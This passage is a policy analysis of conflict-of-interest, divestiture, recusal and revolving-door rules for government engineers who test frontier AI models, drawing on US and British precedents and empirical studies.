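Selling $2 million of stock can produce a large tax bill, so the law lets some officials defer the tax. Under *26 U.S.C. § 1043*, an official first gets a certificate of divestiture, which confirms that the sale is needed to deal with a conflict of interest. They then have 60 days from the sale to reinvest the money in US government securities or approved diversified funds. They pay tax immediately only on any gain they do not reinvest.

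Suppose the engineer's shares cost $200,000 and sell for $2 million, a gain of $1.8 million. At the top federal rate of 20% on long-term gains, the tax would be $360,000. An engineer who reinvested the full $2 million would owe nothing that year. One who reinvested $1.5 million would pay tax on the remaining $500,000, or $100,000. The relief only postpones the tax, because the new investments keep the shares' original $200,000 cost for tax purposes.

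SGEs can't get this relief. An engineer on full-time leave could qualify, but one who did similar work two days a week as an SGE would owe the whole $360,000. Congress could extend the relief to SGEs, but it would need to set a minimum period of service. Otherwise, someone could advise an agency for a few days and use the appointment to diversify large holdings without paying tax.

The relief also helps some AI employees much more than others. The Office of Government Ethics can't certify a sale that has already happened, according to the Code of Federal Regulations, and gains taxed as ordinary income don't qualify. This excludes profits on some stock options. Restricted stock units are also taxed as ordinary pay when the shares arrive, so the relief covers only later gains. An early employee with cheap, long-held shares could defer a large tax bill, while a recent recruit might have almost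 nothing to defer.

An official can sell everything or only enough to get under the $15,000 limit. If the official keeps $15,000 of stock and the price later rises, the Office of Government Ethics will not issue a second certificate of divestiture for the excess.

### Shares that are hard to sell

The engineer may be willing to sell but unable to. Anthropic's employees could sell less than half their stock by the time the company published its 2026 results, which would leave this engineer with at least $1.1 million in stock. MarketWatch reports that the company will release more shares roughly every two weeks after each earnings report over the following year. The engineer would also need to recuse themselves or get a waiver until they had sold all their stock.

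The problem is worse at a private company, which can usually restrict who buys its stock and when. The exemptions for small shareholdings also cover only publicly traded shares. In June 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI shares were still being sold in private deals, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Race Toward IPOs in High-Stakes AI Public Market Debut*. A former employee with $10,000 of Anthropic stock therefore had a conflict in June that the exemption would have covered by late November, although their interest in Anthropic's success was much the same.

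Agencies also tend to waive private stakes, because otherwise they would lose the official. Sacks's remaining crypto investments were mostly private. According to the Senate Banking Committee letter, his waiver was written in the expectation that the price of his interests in the Sequoia Funds would become fixed, and Elizabeth Warren asked whether it had.

A fixed price is a promising solution. If a buyer agrees today to pay $2 million for the engineer's shares next year, the engineer's work at CAISSI won't change what they receive, unless the buyer can't pay. Britain fixed the price of Ian Hogarth's shares in much the same way. US regulations treat pensions similarly. In one example, an engineer at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) is checking whether a former employer follows waste rules, and will receive a pension of $500 a month from that company. The pension does not create a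 section 208 conflict because the checks are unlikely to affect the company's ability to pay it.

A blind trust is less useful for private shares. A trustee would manage them without telling the engineer, but the engineer would know that the trust still held Anthropic stock until they heard that the trustee had sold it.

### Screening

An agency can support recusal with a screening arrangement. The ethics officer gives a list of companies to a gatekeeper, such as a deputy or an assistant, who sends matters involving those companies to someone else. At CAISSI, the gatekeeper could also block the engineer's access to the files from Anthropic's tests. But a screen cannot easily stop the engineer from discussing a result informally with colleagues.

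Screening a director is harder because, under section 208, closely supervising a subordinate's work on a matter counts as taking part in it. If the engineer ran CAISI, a deputy would have to test Anthropic's models and report to somebody else, such as the head of NIST. But minor involvement does not count. In an example in the regulations, a personnel specialist who owns $20,000 of stock in a company her agency is investigating may still tell the investigators how many staff they can hire.

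The National Science Foundation (NSF) has long screened borrowed experts for conflicts of interest. It brings in academics, known as rotators, to help choose which research to fund, often on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Rotators stay out of proposals from their own universities, and a substitute deals with the foundation about any grants they hold. But in 2015 the foundation's inspector general, Allison Lerner, told a House committee that it had mishandled one rotator's conflicts of interest.

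One case does not show how often the foundation's screening fails. But recusal restricts a person's work much less there than it would at CAISSI, since a rotator who stays out of one university's proposals can still work on those from hundreds of others.

### The FDA's cap on waivers

Congress has also tried to limit the number of waivers. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) was already screening committee candidates for conflicts before 2007, according to GAO. That year, Congress passed a law that let the agency grant waivers to committee members only where a committee needed their "essential expertise". The law also capped how many waivers the agency could grant each year, according to the FDA. The cap had reached 11.5% by fiscal year 2012, reports Policy & Medicine's *FDA User Fee Acts* (2012), and Congress removed it from October 2012.

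Supporters of removal worried that vacancies would slow drug approvals. Vacancy rates on FDA committees reached 24% in fiscal year 2012, according to Pink Sheet's *Conflict of Interest Reform*. But the Project On Government Oversight (POGO, 2011) had already disputed this argument in a letter about Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre. It argued that the agency was not struggling to find experts without conflicts, and that the centre seemed to have plenty of room to grant more waivers.

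If POGO was right about the unused waivers, the cap can't have kept the seats empty. The disclosure forms, or having to give up consulting work, might still have put candidates off. The complaint was also much older than the cap. In the early 1990s, an Institute of Medicine committee worried that the FDA's conflict rules were depriving it of expertise without doing much to protect the integrity of its decisions.

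Removing the cap does not seem to have changed much. Pink Sheet predicted at the time that the FDA's practice might stay the same, though empty seats would be easier to fill. It has since reported that senior FDA officials continued to blame strict conflict rules for vacancies, and that staffing on the drug centre's committees improved after years of shortages. Conflicts remained much rarer than in the late 1990s, at least on the gastrointestinal committee. In 2021 the FDA still granted six waivers for one three-day meeting on cancer drugs.

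This is weak evidence about caps, because many other things changed and the FDA may never have reached its cap. The FDA's record-keeping is more clearly worth copying. Its report for fiscal year 2022 gives the number of vacancies on each committee, the number of nominations and how many nominees were willing to serve (FDA). If CAISI published similar figures, along with the reasons candidates gave for withdrawing, Congress could see how many AI experts the ethics rules deter.

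### Do officials follow their recusals?

There seems to be no audit of recusals by officials who work on AI. The closest evidence concerns public health advisers and federal judges, and it suggests that recusal often fails because of carelessness.

In 2009 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services published an audit of special government employees on advisory committees at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. In 2007 the agency had failed to identify or resolve potential conflicts of interest for 64% of them. About 3% had voted on matters from which their waivers excluded them. That 3% is low, but it counts only people whose conflicts the agency had already found and written down. The audit suggests that agencies may miss conflicts far more often than officials ignore the limits in their waivers.

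A separate recusal law requires judges to step aside from any case involving a company whose shares they own. In 2021 The Wall Street Journal reported that 131 federal judges had broken this law in 685 cases since 2010. Some blamed their clerks, and others had misspelled company names on the lists that the courts' screening software used. The 685 cases were a tiny share of all federal cases, but judges should be unusually good at following such a simple rule.

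The journalists could find these failures because judges' financial disclosures and cases are both public. Nobody outside CAISSI could check a junior tester this way, because the tester's disclosure form is confidential and their name may not appear on the test. So CAISSI would need to record each recusal in writing, and someone independent would need to compare those records with the list of who worked on each test.

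### Who enforces the rules

Four bodies share the work of enforcement:

- **Agency ethics officers** review disclosures, advise staff and help to arrange recusals. The Commerce Department's ethics office would decide whether the engineer could test an OpenAI model. An official who discloses all the facts and follows its advice is unlikely to face prosecution.
- **Inspectors general** investigate suspected violations and audit ethics programmes. The Commerce Department has one, but the White House does not. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general across the government in January 2025.
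- **The Justice Department** can prosecute. A violation of section 208 carries up to one year in prison, or five if it is wilful, and the department can seek civil penalties instead. Prosecutions are rare.
- **The Office of Government Ethics** writes the regulations, reviews agencies' ethics programmes and issues certificates of divestiture. It cannot prosecute anyone or veto a waiver.

In February 2025 Trump became the first president to fire a Senate-confirmed director of the ethics office, according to the Senate Banking Committee letter. By May the acting director was Jamieson Greer, who was also the US trade representative. An acting head with a second job in the administration has less time for the role and less independence from the president.

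The office has published much less since then. It lists 16 legal advisories for 2024, two for 2025 (both from before the dismissal) and one for 2026 up to August. Its latest listed survey of conflict-of-interest prosecutions covers 2023 (Office of Government Ethics). In July 2026 it exempted certain career employees from ethics reporting requirements. Ethics officers now have fewer recent advisories to guide them on new problems such as AI stock, but this doesn't prove that agencies enforce the rules less.

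This arrangement works best when the hire is a junior engineer, because the agency can require the engineer to sell conflicting investments or can change the job's duties before the engineer starts. It is least effective for a senior White House adviser, since the White House grants the waiver, has no inspector general and can dismiss the head of the office it consults.

### Ranking the designs by evidence

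**1. Giving the work to someone without the conflict** has the best support. The FDA greatly reduced the share of conflicted votes on one busy committee, and the committee kept working. Studies of committee votes also suggest that a tie to only one company is more worrying than ties to several. The evidence shows that agencies can manage with fewer conflicted experts, but not that this improves their decisions.

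**2. Recusal with a gatekeeper.** The failures among judges and public health advisers are good evidence that an agency shouldn't rely on officials to police themselves. The case for a gatekeeper is based mostly on reasoning, since neither the audit nor the newspaper investigation compared offices with and without one. The judges' misspelled lists also show that screening can fail when the information it uses is wrong.

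**3. Divestiture.** No study appears to compare officials' decisions before and after they sell their shares, so the case for divestiture rests almost entirely on reasoning. That reasoning is strong, because an official who has sold their stock cannot profit from a rise in its price, and an ethics officer can check a sale far more easily than a year of recusals. For anyone who judges a frontier company's model, divestiture is therefore probably a better safeguard than its place in this ranking suggests, though it does not address friendships or the hope of a later job.

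Waivers have the weakest support. In the FDA advisory committee votes that researchers studied, members with conflicts rarely decided the outcome, which suggests that some waivers do little harm. But those members cast only a few of the votes, whereas a single tester or presidential adviser may have much more influence. The agency that grants the waiver also usually wants the expert's help, so it has a reason to underestimate the conflict. A waiver is easiest to defend if the stake is small, the task is narrow, someone else makes the decision and the public can read the terms.

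## Do limits on later jobs protect independence or deter applicants?

An official who has sold all their shares and followed every recusal can still hope for a job at a company they oversee. Studies of patent examiners suggest that this hope can make officials lenient, which is why many governments restrict the work officials may do after they leave. But an AI engineer who plans to return to industry in two years may turn down a government job if these restrictions would make returning harder.

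### What American law forbids

Section 207 of title 18, the main federal law on former officials, mostly restricts contact with the government, not employment. A tester who leaves CAISSI on Friday may start work at OpenAI on Monday, even after two years of testing OpenAI's models. But they may never try to influence a federal agency or court on the company's behalf about any of those tests. These are the main limits in the U.S. Code's *Restrictions on former officers, employees, and elected officials*:

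| Former official | What they may not do on someone else's behalf | How long |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone, including a special government employee (SGE) | Try to influence the government on a specific-party matter they worked on personally and substantially | For life |
| Anyone, including an SGE | Try to influence the government on a specific-party matter that was pending under their responsibility in their last year | Two years |
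| Senior staff | Ask their old agency for official action on any matter | One year |
| Cabinet members and the most senior White House staff | Ask their old agency, or top officials elsewhere in the executive branch, for official action on any matter | Two years |

Whether someone counts as "senior" depends mainly on pay. The threshold is 86.5% of a deputy secretary's salary, or about $197,220 in 2026, excluding bonuses and local additions. The top General Schedule salary without local additions is about $164,000, so the one-year bar doesn't apply to ordinary CAISI testers. It also doesn't apply to special government employees who served fewer than 60 days in their last year, which includes anyone who works one day a week. If Congress raised testers' pay to compete with AI companies, the bar would apply to them too, but the Office of Government Ethics could exempt their posts if the bar made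 the posts too hard to fill.

The lifetime bar is narrow. It does not cover a rule for all frontier developers, because such a rule has no specific parties, and it probably would not cover a test of OpenAI's next model, because that would be a new matter. An official below the senior threshold could draft a testing standard, resign, and lobby CAISI about it for OpenAI the following week. Even senior officials may advise their new colleagues behind the scenes. The law also lets former officials give an agency purely technical information under procedures the agency accepts, so an engineer could often return to explain how a model works.

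A few officials do face limits on which jobs they can take. The Bureau of Reclamation's *Restrictions on Post-Government Employment* notes that the Procurement Integrity Act adds restrictions for some staff who worked on purchases above $10 million. The Act can bar them for a year from accepting pay from the contractor. Senior bank examiners must likewise wait a year after leaving their agency before working for a bank they examined, but AI testers have no equivalent rule.

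Section 207 also sets stricter limits for company employees who join an agency under an older exchange law, chapter 37 of title 5. It classes them as senior whatever their pay, and for a year after leaving they may not even help to represent anyone in connection with a contract with that agency. Tech Force managers are hired under Schedule A, so on a plain reading these extra limits do not apply to them.

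Covington's *Don't Get Stuck in the Revolving Door* (2025), a law firm's guide, warns companies that former officials sometimes turn out to be unable to do crucial parts of their new jobs. LawAI worries that limits on later jobs could interfere with experts' work long after a brief period of service. This risk seems small for an engineer who builds models and rarely speaks to regulators, but it is larger for someone whose next job would involve dealing with CAISI.

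The duty to step back from work involving a prospective employer may be a bigger problem in a short posting. An engineer who starts discussing a job with Anthropic four months before a two-year posting ends must stay out of testing Anthropic's models for a sixth of the posting. If they approach every frontier developer at once, they can't test any of those developers' models.

### Ethics pledges

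Presidents since Bill Clinton have added their own limits through ethics pledges, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Ethics Pledges and Other Executive Branch Appointee Restrictions Since 1993* (2021). The pledges bind political appointees, not career staff. Trump's 2017 pledge barred appointees from lobbying their old agencies for five years, but he revoked it hours before his term ended and released everyone who had signed it. Clinton had done much the same in his last weeks in office, TribLive (2021) reported.

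Biden's pledge extended the one-year bar for senior appointees to two years. All appointees also had to promise not to lobby senior officials until his administration ended or for two years after they left, whichever was later (*President Biden Issues Ethics Executive Order for Appointees*, 2021). The pledge banned "golden parachutes", which are payments from an employer for taking a government job. It also banned "shadow lobbying" for a year, restricting behind-the-scenes advice that section 207 mostly permits.

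The Hill's *Trump axes Biden-era ethics order, lobbying restrictions* (2025) reports that Trump revoked Biden's ethics order on his first day back in office. He did not replace it that day, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *On Day One of His Presidency, Trump Ignored Yet Another Ethics Norm*. Because any president can revoke such an order overnight, it offers the public little protection, and applicants have little idea which rules will apply when they leave government.

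### From government to AI companies

Several officials who worked on AI have since joined AI companies. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, went to Anthropic in 2025, as did Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at Biden's National Security Council. In Britain, Matt Clifford later joined Anthropic, and Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft.

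The fullest count is the Revolving Door Project's *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (2026). By August 2026 it listed 98 former senior officials. The group searched for people from Biden's executive branch who now worked for AI companies or sat on their boards, judged seniority from titles and duties, and checked careers against biographies and government records. It defined the industry broadly to include model developers, chipmakers, defence start-ups, lobbying groups, investment firms and consultancies with AI clients.

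The count shows that 98 officials moved into AI jobs, but not that they had done favours for their new employers, made decisions about them, or even worked on AI in government. The searchers were looking for people who had made this move, so we cannot tell whether former officials chose AI more often than banking or law. Many of the 98 had to find new jobs anyway because their party had lost the election, and the group accepts that some career officials may have been pushed out.

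Dardari (2026), in *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, argues that these hires help the industry get lax rules and lucrative contracts. The Revolving Door Project is particularly concerned that the former officials may return to power under a future Democratic president. Cooling-off periods would do little about that, because even a two-year ban on someone who left in January 2025 would end in January 2027, two years before the next president takes office. Limits on what incoming officials may do for a former employer would matter more.

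### Staying just below the threshold

Federal pay records provide the best evidence that officials care about cooling-off periods. *Closing the Revolving Door* (Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao, 2023) examined about 22 million annual employee records from 2004 to 2021. If officials wanted to avoid the one-year bar, an unusual number of them would earn just less than the salary that triggers it. The paper found this pattern in 33 of the 166 agencies it tested, including the SEC and several bank regulators, after allowing for the usual clustering at the top of pay grades.

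An estimated 49% of staff in these agencies responded to the threshold, and they would give up as much as $6,400 a year to stay below it. They seem to have stayed below it by passing up promotions and accepting smaller raises. The 49% is based on how many fewer staff than expected earned just above the threshold, so it describes well-paid staff better than a whole agency.

The SEC provides a useful check because its staff were exempt from the bar until 2014, and their pay clustered below the threshold only after the exemption ended. After 2014, SEC lawyers just above the threshold brought more cases, including more contested ones, than colleagues just below it. This suggests that the prospect of an outside job had made some of them lenient. But lawyers could choose which side of the threshold to be on. Among those close to it, the share below rose from 64% to 94%, so the few who stayed above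 may have been people who never planned to leave.

The evidence on rule-writing is weaker. The 33 agencies had about 15% fewer paperwork rules than the others, which Kalmenovitz and colleagues interpret as leniency. But the comparison includes agencies as different as the SEC and the Social Security Administration, which would need different amounts of paperwork regardless of their staff's career plans. The estimate has also changed a lot. An earlier version of the paper, summarised in Drexel LeBow's *Closing the Revolving Door* (2023), found clustering in only 13 agencies and put the gap in rules at 51%.

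The researchers also used a model to predict what other policies would do:

| Policy | Leniency | Supply of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Lengthen the bar from one year to two | Down 0.5% | Down 0.13% |
| Abolish the bar | Up 1.7% | Up 0.18% |
| Monitor officials more closely, so that leniency costs them twice as much | Down 50.2% | Down 4.1% |

Longer bars have little effect in the model partly because staff can avoid them by staying below the threshold, whereas nobody can avoid monitoring. But the model assumes, without specifying how, that an agency can double the cost of leniency. One way for CAISSI to do this might be to have a second team repeat part of each test.

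Congressional staff avoid their own one-year lobbying ban in the same way. The ban applies to those who earn at least 75% of a member's salary, which has meant $130,500 since 2009. Wirsching's *Sorting for K Street*, a study of full-time staff from 2001 to 2016, found that pay began to cluster below the threshold after a 2007 law tightened enforcement. In an average year, 1.5% of staff went straight from Congress into lobbying, and moving below the threshold raised a person's chance of doing so by about two percentage points. One staffer reportedly told their boss, "Don't give me this particular pay increase," because it would have triggered the ban. A cooling-off rule for AI officials should therefore depend on their duties, which are harder to adjust than a salary.

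### Do limits put good people off?

The strongest evidence on applicants concerns politicians. By December 2025, 40 US states had restricted lobbying by former officials. In *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2026) compared state legislatures before and after these laws, using states without a law at the time as controls. (Leder-Luis is the fraud researcher who received a White House ethics waiver.) The laws reduced lobbying, with the share of former legislators who registered as lobbyists within a year of leaving falling by 3.9 percentage points, from 6.1%.

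But the number of new candidates also fell by about 15%, and the chance that a candidate would stand unopposed rose 9.4 percentage points from 31%. Independents and moderates were most likely to stay away. The fall in candidates is surprisingly large, given that only about 12% of legislators ever became lobbyists. The results on candidates' education were mixed, and Fisman and colleagues cite an Italian study in which similar limits led to better-educated politicians.

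Evidence on appointed regulators is thinner. Kalmenovitz and colleagues describe a study by Law and Long of state commissioners who regulate electricity prices. Limits on later jobs lowered electricity prices for industrial customers for a time but did not affect household prices. Commissioners under these limits also served shorter terms and had more trouble finding private-sector jobs, which may mean the states were attracting weaker candidates.

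More encouragingly, a study by Brancaccio and Kang, which Fisman and colleagues summarise, found that municipal bonds became simpler when states limited the later jobs of the officials who issued them. This fits the idea that officials had been designing complicated bonds to suit the banks that sold them. The finding is also a reason to consider limits for people who write AI rules, because they may have a similar motive.

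None of these studies covers engineers. Lobbying is an obvious next job for a state legislator, so a lobbying ban takes away a valuable option. Engineers would usually rather build models, so they would probably mind such a ban less. But a ban on working for AI companies at all would probably deter far more engineers than these studies suggest.

### Britain's appointments committee

British rules can apply to the job itself. Former ministers and senior officials must seek advice before they accept an outside post, and the adviser can recommend a delay or conditions such as a ban on lobbying. The rules exist to stop people from gaining an unfair advantage from what they learned in government, according to the Scottish Government's *Employment after government*. Until October 2025, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA) advised the most senior people.

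ACOBA could not block an appointment or punish anyone who ignored its advice. One of its last cases was Sunak's job at Anthropic. The committee accepted that people might think the company was gaining unfair influence while Britain debated how to regulate AI, but it could only recommend conditions, including that he not lobby the British government for two years after leaving office. *Revolving-doors shakeup* (Markson, 2025) reports that Eric Pickles, a former chair, told members of Parliament in June 2025 that the committee was "dead in the water, next to useless".

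The government closed ACOBA on 13 October 2025. The prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards, Laurie Magnus, now handles cases involving ministers, and the Civil Service Commission handles those involving the most senior officials, according to the Institute for Government. Ministers who seriously break the rules may have to repay their severance pay. But the rules still "belong to the government", as the head of the commission put it (Stuart, 2025, in *Advising on exits*), so the new advisers cannot make them stricter on their own.

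The commission also approves the AI Security Institute's exceptions to normal hiring, so it now has a role both when people enter government and when they leave. However, it advises on later jobs only for the top two civil service grades. A tester who wants to move from the institute to Anthropic would normally apply to their own department for approval, and the department may be reluctant to impose limits that make the institute's jobs less attractive.

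### Which limits suit a two-year AI posting?

A narrow ban would stop former officials from working on matters they had handled and from lobbying their old office for a year. To be effective, it would have to cover behind-the-scenes advice and apply to testers regardless of pay. It would mainly stop companies from buying access to a tester's old colleagues. Most engineers would lose few job opportunities, because AI companies want them for their technical skills. But because companies could still hire testers for those skills, the ban would do little to stop a tester from going easy on a company they hoped to join.

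A broad ban on working for any frontier developer would address that hope directly. It would also cover officials who favour the whole industry because any of half a dozen companies might hire them. But after a two-year posting, even a one-year ban would keep an engineer out of the industry for three years, long enough for their skills to become dated. Company employees on leave could not return to their jobs at all. None of the studies tested a ban this broad, so a government would accept a large and fairly predictable loss of applicants for an uncertain gain.

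Under a compromise based on the rule for bank examiners, testers could join any developer except those whose models they had tested in their last six months on the job. If CAISSI assigned each tester no work on two of the six main developers' models during that time, every tester could still join either of those two. A tester who planned to join one of them might judge its rivals too harshly, but a second team could help catch that.

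The limits could also depend on the new job. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) argues that limits should vary with both the agency and the role a person takes afterwards. An engineer who joins OpenAI's research team could face fewer limits than one who joins its Washington office. A director who approves results, or an official who writes rules for the whole industry, could reasonably face a broader ban than either engineer.

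Broader bans would be fairer if the government kept paying people while they waited. Six months at the General Schedule maximum would cost $98,600 per person, adding 25% to the salary cost of a two-year posting. For a team of 50, with about 25 people leaving each year, the cost would be about $2.5 million a year. The wait would also protect the companies' secrets, because much of what a tester knew about rivals' unreleased models would be out of date after six months.

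Paying people during a cooling-off period would not remove the deterrent, because six months' government salary is only about 15% of what Anthropic spends on an average employee in the same period. A company that badly wanted a tester could also make up the difference with a signing bonus, which would weaken the ban. Paid cooling-off therefore seems worth trying first for the few people who approve test results or write the rules, because the risk is greatest there and the cost would be small.
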